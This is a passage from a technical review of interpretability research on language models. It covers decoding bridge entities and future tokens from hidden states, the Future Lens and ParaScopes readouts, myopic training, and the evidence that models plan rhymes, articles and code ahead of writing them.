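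Not every decodable word affects the output. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states while it read the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks, so the readout didn't show which task depended on it. The test used only eight passages, but the difference in the swap's effect was very clear.

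The main technical limitation is that the J-lens has only one vector per token. Lennon's full name takes more than one token, and the researchers expect such mismatches to explain some of the failed swaps. In a related test where the prompt named the entity, the matching answer came first in 76 of 192 swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures involved entities whose J-lens vector was only weakly present before the swap. A failed swap can therefore mean either that the model didn't use the entity or that the experimenter changed the wrong direction.

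### How a swap can mislead

An intervention can also activate a circuit that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the model answers "Yoko Ono" from a memorised link to the song, while its later layers contain an unused circuit for looking up a musician's spouse. Inserting a strong representation of Prince could activate this circuit and make the model name Prince's spouse. The experimenter would conclude that the bridge entity determines the answer, although it played no role in the original run.

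The strength of the intervention matters even when both routes are active. Suppose the shortcut from Dallas adds 3 points to the score for Austin, and the route through Texas adds 2. If the experimenter swaps Texas for California at the original strength, Austin keeps 3 points and Sacramento gets 2, so the answer stays the same. At double strength, Sacramento gets 4 points and becomes the answer. The bridge entity could therefore look irrelevant at the original strength and decisive at double strength, even though it contributed two fifths of the original score in both cases. In the test with 192 swaps, doubling the strength raised the number of successes from 76 to 101.

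It helps to keep the intervention close to the values that occur in ordinary runs, as the J-lens swap does at its normal setting by exchanging two existing amounts. It also helps to remove the bridge entity without adding another. If the score for Yoko Ono then falls, the original run was using something that the experimenter removed. If the score doesn't fall, a successful swap may have activated a route that the original run didn't use, although a second copy of the information could also keep the score up.

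The workspace paper includes a rough version of the removal test. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on two-hop prompts fell, and in the most extensive version it dropped to near zero. Simple classification tasks were almost unaffected, so the removal didn't just damage the model's abilities in general. But it removes ten concepts at a time from many layers and positions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bridge entity.

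### What remains without Patchscopes

Even without the Patchscope results, there is good evidence that some models use bridge entities. The best evidence comes from the swaps in Claude models, because the answers change to match the new entity. Ye and colleagues also trained small transformers that learned to do this when memorised associations between real names couldn't help.

Much less evidence remains for the six Llama and Pythia models that Biran and colleagues studied. Knockout and vocabulary projection still suggest that information from the starting entity reaches the last token mostly in the middle layers, and back-patching still shows that many wrong answers are recoverable. In Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, strengthening the representation of the bridge entity tended to move the output in the expected direction, although often only slightly.

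We lose the evidence that these models identify the bridge entity at "Imagine" in early layers, and the estimates of how often they do. The J-lens can't easily replace that evidence, because its readouts in the Claude models are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Biran and colleagues' average first decodable layers fall largely within the first third of their models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to detect what is there.

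There is some independent evidence for the order of the hops, but it comes from arithmetic rather than factual queries. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranks 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later (with the model's depth scaled to 100 layers), and 49 only near the end. Patching experiments confirmed that each number affects the result at these depths. Looking up facts may work differently, so the most useful next step would be to swap bridge entities at different layers in Llama, using queries that have passed a shortcut filter. This would show directly at which layer the answer "Yoko Ono" stops depending on John Lennon.

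## Decoding tokens several steps ahead

Readouts of future tokens are easier to check than readouts of bridge entities, because researchers can compare them with the text the model goes on to write. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", whereas a model may never write a bridge entity such as "John Lennon". The output doesn't show when the model predicted "York", however, since it might have done so only once "New" was part of the text.

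In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues compared four readouts for decoding future tokens from a single hidden state in GPT-J. They knew of no earlier work that focused on this task. Later readouts cover whole paragraphs but have many of the same problems.

### Four readouts

Let $T$ be the position of the last source token, "in", and let $N$ be the number of steps beyond the next token, so "New" is at $N=0$, "York" at $N=1$ and "City" at $N=2$. Each of the four readouts predicts the token that GPT-J outputs at step $N$ from the hidden state $h_T^\ell$.

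Two of the methods are linear maps. The first multiplies the vector by a trained matrix to get a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. The second predicts the last-layer hidden state that GPT-J will have $N$ positions later, and GPT-J's own final step converts this into token scores. This second map extends the tuned lens from later layers to later positions. Both methods use a separate matrix for each of the 28 layers and each value of $N$ from 0 to 3.

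The other two readouts insert the vector into a decoding prompt, at the last token and at the layer the vector came from. For one, the researchers wrote four fixed prompts, including "The multi-tokens present here are" and "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". For the other, they trained a prompt made of ten vectors that take the place of token embeddings.

The texts come from the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus. The researchers used 100,000 positions to train the linear maps, 10,000 of these to train the prompts, and another 1,000 for testing.

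### "New York City" through the learned prompt

For layer 14, the procedure works as follows:

1. Run GPT-J on "Madison Square Garden is located in" and save the vector at "in" after layer 14.
2. Start a second run on the ten learned vectors. After layer 14, overwrite the hidden state at the tenth position with the saved vector and continue to layer 28.
3. Read the next-token prediction at the tenth position. For $N=0$, it should be "New".
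4. Append "New" to the ten vectors, whatever the readout predicted in step 3, and read the prediction at this new position. For $N=1$, it should be "York".
5. Append "York" as well. For $N=2$, the prediction should be "City".

Training uses step 4. Write $G$ for GPT-J, which turns a sequence into probabilities for the next token. The readout's probabilities after "New" are

$$\hat y = G\big([c_1,\ldots,c_{10},\text{New}] \;\big\|\; \bar h_{10}^{\ell} \leftarrow h_T^{\ell}\big),$$

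where the part after the double bar is the insertion. If $y$ is GPT-J's ordinary prediction after "Madison Square Garden is located in New", training adjusts the ten vectors to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\hat y; y)$, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. GPT-J's weights stay frozen, and each layer gets its own prompt.

### How often the readouts are right

A readout is correct if its most probable token matches GPT-J's at that step. The table gives each readout's accuracy at its best layer.

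| Readout | Trained numbers | Sees the tokens in between | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 206 million per matrix | No | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to a future hidden state | 17 million per matrix | No | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Fixed prompts | None | Yes | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 40,960 per layer | Yes | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

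Pal and colleagues built a bigram baseline, which predicts each token from the one before it using counts from 900,000 Pile documents. It scored 20.1% at $N=1$. The learned prompt was more than twice as accurate, while the fixed prompts barely matched the baseline.

For tokens beyond the next one, the learned prompt worked best with vectors from the middle layers, and layer 14 was best for $N=1$. Accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. The result doesn't depend on multi-token names like New York City. On these names alone, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% for $N=1$, 2 and 3, slightly lower than on text in general.

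Accuracy at $N=1$ rises steeply with GPT-J's confidence in its next-token prediction:

| GPT-J's confidence | Learned prompt right at $N=1$ |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

Pal and colleagues suggest that users can generally trust the readout when the model is confident. That is reasonable advice for predicting what GPT-J will write, but it is weaker evidence about the hidden state, because GPT-J is often most confident in the middle of boilerplate or a stock phrase, where the bigram baseline would also do well. A bigram score for each confidence group would show how much the vector contributes. If the four groups cover the whole test set, the overall accuracy of 48.4% also means that the most confident group contains at most about a third of the cases.

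### The tokens in between

To simplify the analysis, Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J correctly predicted the next token of the source text. This excludes positions where the text continues unexpectedly, and later tokens are probably harder to predict there too. The 48.4% is therefore likely to be higher than the accuracy over all positions.

A bigger problem is that, according to the paper's equations, the prompts are given the correct earlier tokens, unlike the linear maps. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Opening AI's Black Box*), Pal confirms this for $N=2$ and $N=3$ and explains that one wrong token would usually make the following ones wrong too.

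The fixed prompts become more accurate the further ahead they predict, from 20.8% to 36.5%, because the decoding run contains more of the target text. At $N=3$, it already contains three tokens of that text, and a language model can often predict a fourth token from three. The linear maps receive none of these tokens, and their accuracy falls with distance, as expected if a hidden state contains less information about tokens further away.

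The bigram baseline is therefore too weak beyond $N=1$. A fair baseline at $N=2$ is a trigram model, which predicts "City" from "New York", and at $N=3$ it is a model that uses three tokens. Pal told The Cognitive Revolution that these baselines were too large to compute at the time. It would be easier to run GPT-J on "New York" alone and count how often it gives the right continuation. The learned prompt's lead over the fixed prompts, which have the same tokens in context, shrinks from about 28 percentage points at $N=1$ to 14 at $N=2$ and 10 at $N=3$. With more of the true text in context, the inserted vector is needed to explain less of the success.

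The linear maps provide cleaner evidence, although they score lower. At $N=1$, the better one scored 29.2%, nine points above the bigram baseline, without seeing "New" and without any further layers that could work out "York". With 1,000 test positions, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The vector at "in" often contains the prediction "New", so the map could be using that to predict "York", much as the bigram baseline does. The nine-point gap suggests that the map also uses something else in the vector. For $N=2$ and $N=3$, the paper doesn't include the right baseline for a linear map, which would predict "City" from "New" without seeing "York".

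### The learned prompt without a hidden state

The fairest baseline for the learned prompt would be a prompt of the same length, trained the same way but never given a hidden state. It would measure how well ten optimised vectors and the word "New" predict "York" on their own.

The paper's charts should already contain this baseline, because they show accuracy for every layer, including the last. A vector inserted after layer 28 determines the prediction at its own position, as with the logit lens, but no later position can attend to it. When the readout then predicts "York", it can use only the ten learned vectors and "New". The accuracy for layer 28 at $N=1$ is therefore what a trained prompt achieves without the hidden state.

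This point needs checking against the code before anyone relies on it. If the insertion works exactly as the equations describe, accuracy at $N=0$ must be 100% at layer 28, because GPT-J's final vector goes through its own final step. The paper reports 97.0% for both kinds of prompt, so the implementation probably differs from the equations in some detail.

In one example, Pal and colleagues applied the learned prompt to every hidden state of "Marty McFly from" and had GPT-J generate four tokens for each. For the vectors at "from", the outputs begin to mention a movie in the early layers, and "Back to the" appears from layer 17. At layer 25, the output is "Back to the Future". At layer 28, it is "Back future." and a line break. Both outputs start with "Back", so that word and the learned prompt were not enough for GPT-J to produce the title. The vector from layer 25 must have contributed.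 This is only one example, and the researchers presumably chose it because it works well.

The same reasoning casts doubt on Pal and colleagues' reading of the peak in the middle layers as a sign that these layers encode information about later tokens. A vector inserted at layer 25 can influence later positions only through the attention of layers 26 to 28, so accuracy would fall in the last layers even if the vectors still contained everything needed for "York". Vectors from early layers may not yet contain enough context. We should expect these two limits together to produce a peak in the middle. Inserting late vectors at an earlier layer, as many Patchscopes do, would show whether the information really fades in the later layers.

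### What the trained vectors do

Ten vectors can't store the continuations of 10,000 training texts, so the learned prompt is unlikely to succeed by memorising them. Its contribution is harder to describe than a written prompt's because, as Pal says in the interview, the researchers got gibberish when they converted the vectors back into words.

The learned prompt may make GPT-J treat the inserted vector as a summary of earlier text and continue from there. Prompts trained for $N=1$ also work well for $N=2$ and $N=3$, which fits this explanation better than the idea that the prompt retrieves a stored token from one particular distance. If the first explanation is right, the vector needs to contain only something like "a location in the US, Madison Square Garden". At the position of "New", layers 15 to 28 can attend to the vector and work out "York", much as they would in the original run.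 As is usual with this kind of decoding, the decoding run could add the missing token itself, and here training rewards that.

A better test would use two texts that share the next token but differ after it. GPT-J should continue "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York" and "Princeton University is located in" with "New Jersey". The researchers would insert the vector from each text into the same learned prompt and append "New" both times. If the readout gives "York" for one and "Jersey" for the other, the difference must come from the vectors, because the prompt and the appended "New" are the same. The test would still not show whether the vector contained "York" itself or only the name of the arena.

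The experiment in *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) supports the claim that GPT-J can often produce later tokens when it is given one earlier hidden state, a suitable prompt and the tokens in between. This is weaker than the claim on the study's project page that at "from" GPT-J "already knows that it wants to say Back to the Future".

### The next token from earlier layers

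Ghandeharioun and colleagues studied the case $N=0$, where their repetition prompt outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 upwards. They wanted to know how early in the computation a model has settled on its next token. They tested Llama 2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J and Pythia 12B on texts from the Pile, using the same accuracy measure as Future Lens.

The prompt's largest gain was 98% in layers 18 to 22, presumably relative to the other readouts. The paper concludes that hidden states in early layers mostly carry the information for the prediction regardless of their context.

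That seems right if "information for the prediction" includes information from which the prediction can be computed. But the model may not yet have computed the token at that layer, since the later layers of the decoding run can still do so. The logit lens may therefore be less accurate partly because the prediction really was unfinished.

In this experiment, a well-designed written prompt outperformed a trained linear map, so the four fixed prompts in Future Lens may have done poorly more because of their wording than because they were untrained. They were written to make GPT-J talk about a concept, whereas the task is to continue a text. Nobody seems to have tried a prompt that repeats short phrases, such as "New York City → New York City", on the Future Lens test set. If it did nearly as well as the learned prompt, there would be much less reason to worry about what training adds.

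### Whole paragraphs

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, try to read the whole next paragraph at the line break before it. Their main model is Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote the texts itself in response to a million prompts for articles, chapters and similar pieces. They use two readouts:

- The continuation readout runs the model on a blank prompt that consists of a start marker and a paragraph break. It replaces the hidden states of the break at every layer with those from the original text, and the model then writes up to 128 tokens.
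- The embedding readout is a trained linear map from the hidden states of several layers to a vector of 1,024 numbers. SONAR, a separate system that converts text into such vectors and back, turns the result into a paragraph.

Unlike Future Lens, both readouts use hidden states from several layers. In the continuation readout, later tokens can attend to the original state at every layer, which they can't do when the state is inserted only at a late layer. The output is the text the model generates when it can attend to the break but to none of the text before it.

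The researchers compared the output with the paragraph the model actually wrote. They measured the similarity of text embeddings, where 1 means identical, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the match in subject and details. The baselines are a blank prompt, a blank prompt followed by the first few tokens of the real paragraph, and a new attempt at the paragraph given all the preceding text. A dash marks a value the paper shows only in a chart.

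| What the paragraph comes from | Similarity | Related subject or closer | At least basic details shared | Some supporting facts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| First 5 real tokens | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| First 10 real tokens | – | 51% | – | – |
| Continuation readout | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Embedding readout | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

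According to the abstract, the readouts recover information "equivalent to 5+ tokens of future context". This means that their paragraphs resemble the real one about as much as paragraphs the model writes after seeing the real one's first five tokens. It doesn't show that the readouts can identify those tokens. The embedding readout is good at recovering the subject but poor at recovering specifics. The continuation readout is less consistent, but it gets supporting facts right five times as often.

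Part of the continuation readout's score comes from the last layer's hidden state, which already determines the probabilities for the first token of the paragraph. This gives the readout much the same advantage as a blank prompt that reveals one real token, so that prompt is a better baseline than a blank prompt alone.

Neither the blank prompt nor the revealed tokens control for information about the text so far. The prompts state the title and the topics to cover, and the next paragraph of an article about the Maya will probably also be about the Maya. A hidden state that encodes only the topic would let both readouts easily beat the blank prompt. To control for this, the researchers could train the same linear map on an embedding of the preceding text instead of the hidden states. They could also check whether a decoded paragraph resembles the next paragraph more than it resembles others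 from the same article.

The same concern applies to Pochinkov and colleagues' attempt to read an outline of the whole text from the line break after the prompt. The decoded outline matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases but shared even minimal details in only 24%. The prompt has just named the subject, so recovering it is little evidence of what the model has worked out for later paragraphs. Pochinkov and colleagues call these results relatively weak.

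A smaller experiment with Gemma 2 9B avoids part of the problem by using texts whose two paragraphs are about unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. Over 20 pairs, the continuation readout's average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 for tokens before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. A summary of the first paragraph couldn't produce this jump. The hidden states at the break contain the topic of the next paragraph, although the model presumably only had to take it from the prompt.

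They conclude that the model is relatively myopic and plans a paragraph at the break before it. The low value before the break is weak evidence for this, because the readout has the model continue the text. In the middle of a paragraph about blockchain, the right continuation is more about blockchain, even if the hidden state also contains the next topic. Testing whether it does would require a decoding prompt that elicits the next paragraph instead.

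### Which models, and how far ahead

The evidence is strongest for the next token, which researchers have decoded from intermediate layers of four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The evidence for the token after that comes only from GPT-J. The linear maps predict this token from a single hidden state better than a bigram baseline does, and the learned prompt suggests that much more can be recovered with the help of GPT-J's own layers. The published accuracies for two and three tokens beyond the next have no adequate baseline, so they don't show how much information the hidden state adds to the visible tokens.

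In Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 9B, the next paragraph's topic can be decoded from the hidden states at a paragraph break, at least when the prompt has already announced it, but details can be decoded only occasionally. All these models are small by current standards, and Pal and colleagues and Pochinkov and colleagues each list their reliance on essentially one model as a limitation. Larger models might score higher on the same tests because their hidden states carry more information about later text, or because they are better at inferring that text in the decoding run, and the score wouldn't distinguish the two. A higher score also wouldn't show whether the model uses the later tokens to choose the earlier ones, which planning requires.

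## Telling a plan from a predictable continuation

A later token can be easy to decode simply because the text is predictable. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from the model's hidden states, but writing them takes no planning. "New York City" may be a similar case, because the information GPT-J must compute at "in" to predict "New" also makes "York" easy to guess.

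### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Later positions often use information from earlier hidden states. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two reasons why the earlier states might contain that information. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help predict later ones. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and later positions happen to need the same information.

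Ordinary training can produce both, because it adds up the prediction errors at all positions. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights as used at position $i$ (in practice, all positions share the same weights), and let $\ell_j$ be the error at position $j$. Training then follows the gradient

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ reward computation that helps with the immediate prediction, while those with $j > i$ encourage pre-caching by rewarding computation at one position that reduces the error at a later one. Wu and colleagues train models without the $j > i$ terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts the computation at an earlier position to help a later one. If the myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching matters.

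They first tried a synthetic task that a small model can hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)x_n.$$

The model doesn't need the sine of the current number at position $n$, because the sum starts with the previous number. But if it computes each sine when the number arrives, a later position only has to add ten sines that are already computed. Linear probes found the current sine in the ordinary model's hidden states after the first layer, even for $p = 0.01$, when about 90% of the sines are never needed. A linear probe can't compute the sine from the number, so the model must have computed it. The myopic models mostly failed, with a scaled error between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering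 zero gives an error of 1.26, and the ordinary models had errors below 0.1.

On natural text, pre-caching made much less difference. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 64-token passages. The table gives each version's prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) on held-out text.

| Version of GPT-2 | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
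| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, using the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so breadcrumbs alone account for about 94% of the reduction. The third row shows that ordinary GPT-2 loses very little next-token accuracy by preparing for later tokens.

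The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size across Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models do more pre-caching. However, they started these runs from models that had already had ordinary training, so the myopic versions first had to unlearn any pre-caching. Larger models may have had more to unlearn, which could explain part of the trend.

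These results make decoded future tokens weaker evidence of planning, because "York" could be decodable even from the hidden states of a model that never prepares for later tokens. Running the Future Lens readouts on the myopic GPT-2 would show how much of their accuracy depends on pre-caching.

But a small gap doesn't rule out planning. People who write couplets often choose the rhyme first, so a model that guesses the rhyme word can better predict the words leading up to it. Myopic training would also reward this guess, because it helps with the immediate prediction. Conversely, the model in the sine task prepares for later positions without planning any output.

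### What counts as a plan

Later studies define planning by how a representation affects the text a model writes. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write it more than one token later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be only forward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

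Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, use similar conditions and make the second one measurable by requiring the words in between to make the planned word more likely. The definition in Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, is stricter about the representation. It requires a single feature that points to the later token, meaning that the token is among the top results when the logit lens is applied to the feature's direction. Subtracting that feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token. The definition is looser about the text, since the new words don't have to suit any particular later word.

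In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish what a probe can find from what the model uses. They call a hidden state "planning-compatible" if a probe can predict the later word from it much better than from other positions. They call it a "causally active planning site" if replacing it redirects the model towards a different rhyme.

| Definition | Later word readable | Intervention changes the later word | Intervention changes the words before it | Those words suit the later word |
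|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maar and colleagues | Not tested directly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nainani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Ma and Rui, planning-compatible | Yes | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Ma and Rui, active site | Not required | Yes | Not required | Not required |

### One couplet through the tests

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also included the swap of Texas for California. They asked the model to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The tests go as follows:

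1. Decode the hidden state at the line break. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active there, before the model has written any of the second line.
2. Suppress the "rabbit" features. The model now writes "His hunger was a powerful habit".
3. Add a word that doesn't fit, such as "green". The model can be made to end the line with it, although it doesn't rhyme.
4. Compare the words before the ending. "Like a starving" has become "a powerful", which suits a habit much better than a rabbit.

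The first step alone would be weak evidence, because few words rhyme with "grab it" and the line mentions a carrot. A readout that picked up only those two clues could also produce "rabbit". The second and third steps show that the representation influences the last word, and the fourth suggests that it influences the words leading up to it. However, Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders can't reproduce it.

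Their own method adds a fifth step, which is to delete the first line and have the model complete "His hunger was a powerful" without it. If the model often writes "habit", the line does lead up to that word. "Like a starving" would be less convincing, since "wolf" or "dog" would fit about as well as "rabbit".

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met their criteria at any point in the line. The features that promote "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote it, alongside features for similar sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The researchers call this improvisation. The wording also suggests it, because "crunchy" suits the carrot and not the habit.

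This negative result depends partly on how a plan is defined. A feature for the sound "-it" doesn't represent a particular word, so it can't count as a plan under that definition. Hanna and Ameisen, by contrast, regard features for rhyme sounds as the most likely planning features in couplets.

### Readable at the line break but not used there

Ma and Rui repeated the first two steps on models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme word and tested them on another 200. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. For Gemma 3, the largest difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

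They also trained probes on ordinary text, and these predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, so they conclude that the models build a special representation for rhyming. But the earlier text reveals more about the target word in a couplet than in ordinary text. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a probe that detects only "fright" has a good chance of guessing "night". The hidden state at the line break may therefore contain only the word the model has already read.

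To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui ran the couplet twice, once with "fright" and once with "fear". They copied hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". In one success, the prompt supplied "and hoped that" and the model continued with "someone would appear". The table gives the success rates when they replaced the hidden states at one position in all layers at once, over five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each.

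| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing every layer at "fright" is almost the same as editing the word in the prompt, so the first column mostly measures how well each model rhymes. The second column tests whether the model uses the rhyme information at the line break. In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme can be decoded there, and changing it changes the output. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, the rhyme can also be decoded, but replacing it has almost no effect. If a Patchscope produced "night" from the line break in these two models, it would correctly show that the rhyme can be decoded there, but it would be misleading as evidence of how they write the couplet.

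Even so, the near-zero rates don't prove that the two models make no use of the line break. Positions after the line break can also attend directly to "fright", which is still in the prompt. If a model uses both sources but relies mainly on the word itself, replacing only the line break would have little effect. Blocking those later positions from attending to "fright" would test for this.

When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B, the last word had a strong effect in early layers, and the effect shifted to the line break at around layer 30. The effect there peaked at 63%, but with only five prompt pairs, the confidence interval is 48% to 78%. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of this peak, while randomly chosen heads had no effect. The model moves rhyme information to the line break and uses it, which shows that it plans a rhyme sound. The test doesn't establish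 that the model has chosen a particular word or that it writes the words in between to lead up to that word.

### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues measured this in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took ten groups of rhyming words and averaged the hidden states at the end of lines from each group. They subtracted one group's average from another's to get a steering vector, then added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. The vector redirected the rhyme about as often as the models rhymed without steering, except in a few models that rhymed poorly.

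They argue that this shows forward planning, since changing an earlier position could not predictably change a later word if the earlier position contained no plan. But editing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt also predictably changes the later rhyme, even in a model that chooses its rhyme at the last moment, so a predictable change alone doesn't show a plan. Steering usually worked on the last word in lower layers, where the hidden state probably represents little more than the word itself. Steering at the line break is better evidence, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The result for Gemma 3 27B agrees with Ma and Rui's.

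Their test of the words leading up to the rhyme is more informative. Gemma 2 9B continued a line ending in "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards the rhyme "-ain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain". The researchers then removed the first line and the last word and had the model supply the last word. "Rain" is a natural choice after "sun and", even when the model has no first line to rhyme with.

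In all 23 models, the original rhyme sound came back more often than chance, as estimated from how often the other rhyme sounds appeared. With steering, the new sound appeared at similar rates. The paper concludes that implicit planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters.

Vocabulary could explain some of this effect. Many words ending in "-ight" are about light and darkness, and lines that end in them probably share that imagery. A steering vector averaged over such lines may push the second line towards the same imagery, which would make "light" or "night" more likely without any planning for the rhyme. Comparing the rhyming endings with words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "glow" and "dusk", would help separate the effect of imagery from that of planning.

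Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used features similar to those in Lindsey and colleagues' study to trace how the models complete couplets. In the larger models, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active partway through the second line. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Until then, the rhyme has little effect on what the model writes.

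The researchers also suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The 14B model, which normally rhymed about 60% of the time, produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the earlier words in the steered lines didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With steering towards the new rhyme still on, the model produced it about equally often whether it continued from the beginning of a steered line or from the beginning of the original one.

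The two studies reach different conclusions about Qwen3 partly because they test different things. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue to steer, so the model is strongly pushed toward the new rhyme whatever the words in between are. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, which leaves the second line as the only clue and makes a small effect easier to detect. Both results could be right if the models prepare only the last two or three words.

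Hanna and Ameisen found some support for this. In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model had a feature for one specific word, such as "night", that became active before the phrase "in the night". When they activated such features while models continued children's stories, larger models more often wrote whole phrases that suited the word. But few of the steered stories contained the word, stayed coherent and also adapted the context to it.

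### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The shortest plans are easier to test. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", but only because the next word is likely to be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on such sentences. All of them usually wrote "a", the more common article, when it was correct. Only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest models, 0.6B and 1.7B, always wrote "a".

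In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at "is" and fed into features that promote "an". When the researchers set such planning features to zero in cases where a model had succeeded, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, the probability rose a lot, including in the 4B and 8B models. Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help.

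The "accountant" feature might directly promote "an" because the two often occur together. To check this, the researchers changed the planning features while keeping all other features fixed. The effect on the output became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, as expected if the model uses the planned word to choose the article.

Another task shows that a model can work out a later word without using it to choose the word before it. For "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the right continuation is "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still chose the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". This task also answers the objection that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, since it is much less plausible that a model treats "is 1" that way.

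Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. In all 23 models, steering at the question mark towards a different answer also shifted the choice between the articles "a" and "an". However, their steering vector might contain the article itself, because it comes from questions whose answers take different articles. Ruling this out would require a check like Hanna and Ameisen's with fixed features.

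### Plans in code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their criteria to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B solves correctly. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't classify the other 36. In one task, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, written `x[1]` in Python. A feature pointing to "1" is already active when the model is about to write the comma that introduces this sorting rule. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

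The version of the model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It sometimes planned for the wrong token. For example, when writing a formula for tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features restored the right answer. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves existing plans rather than creating the ability to plan.

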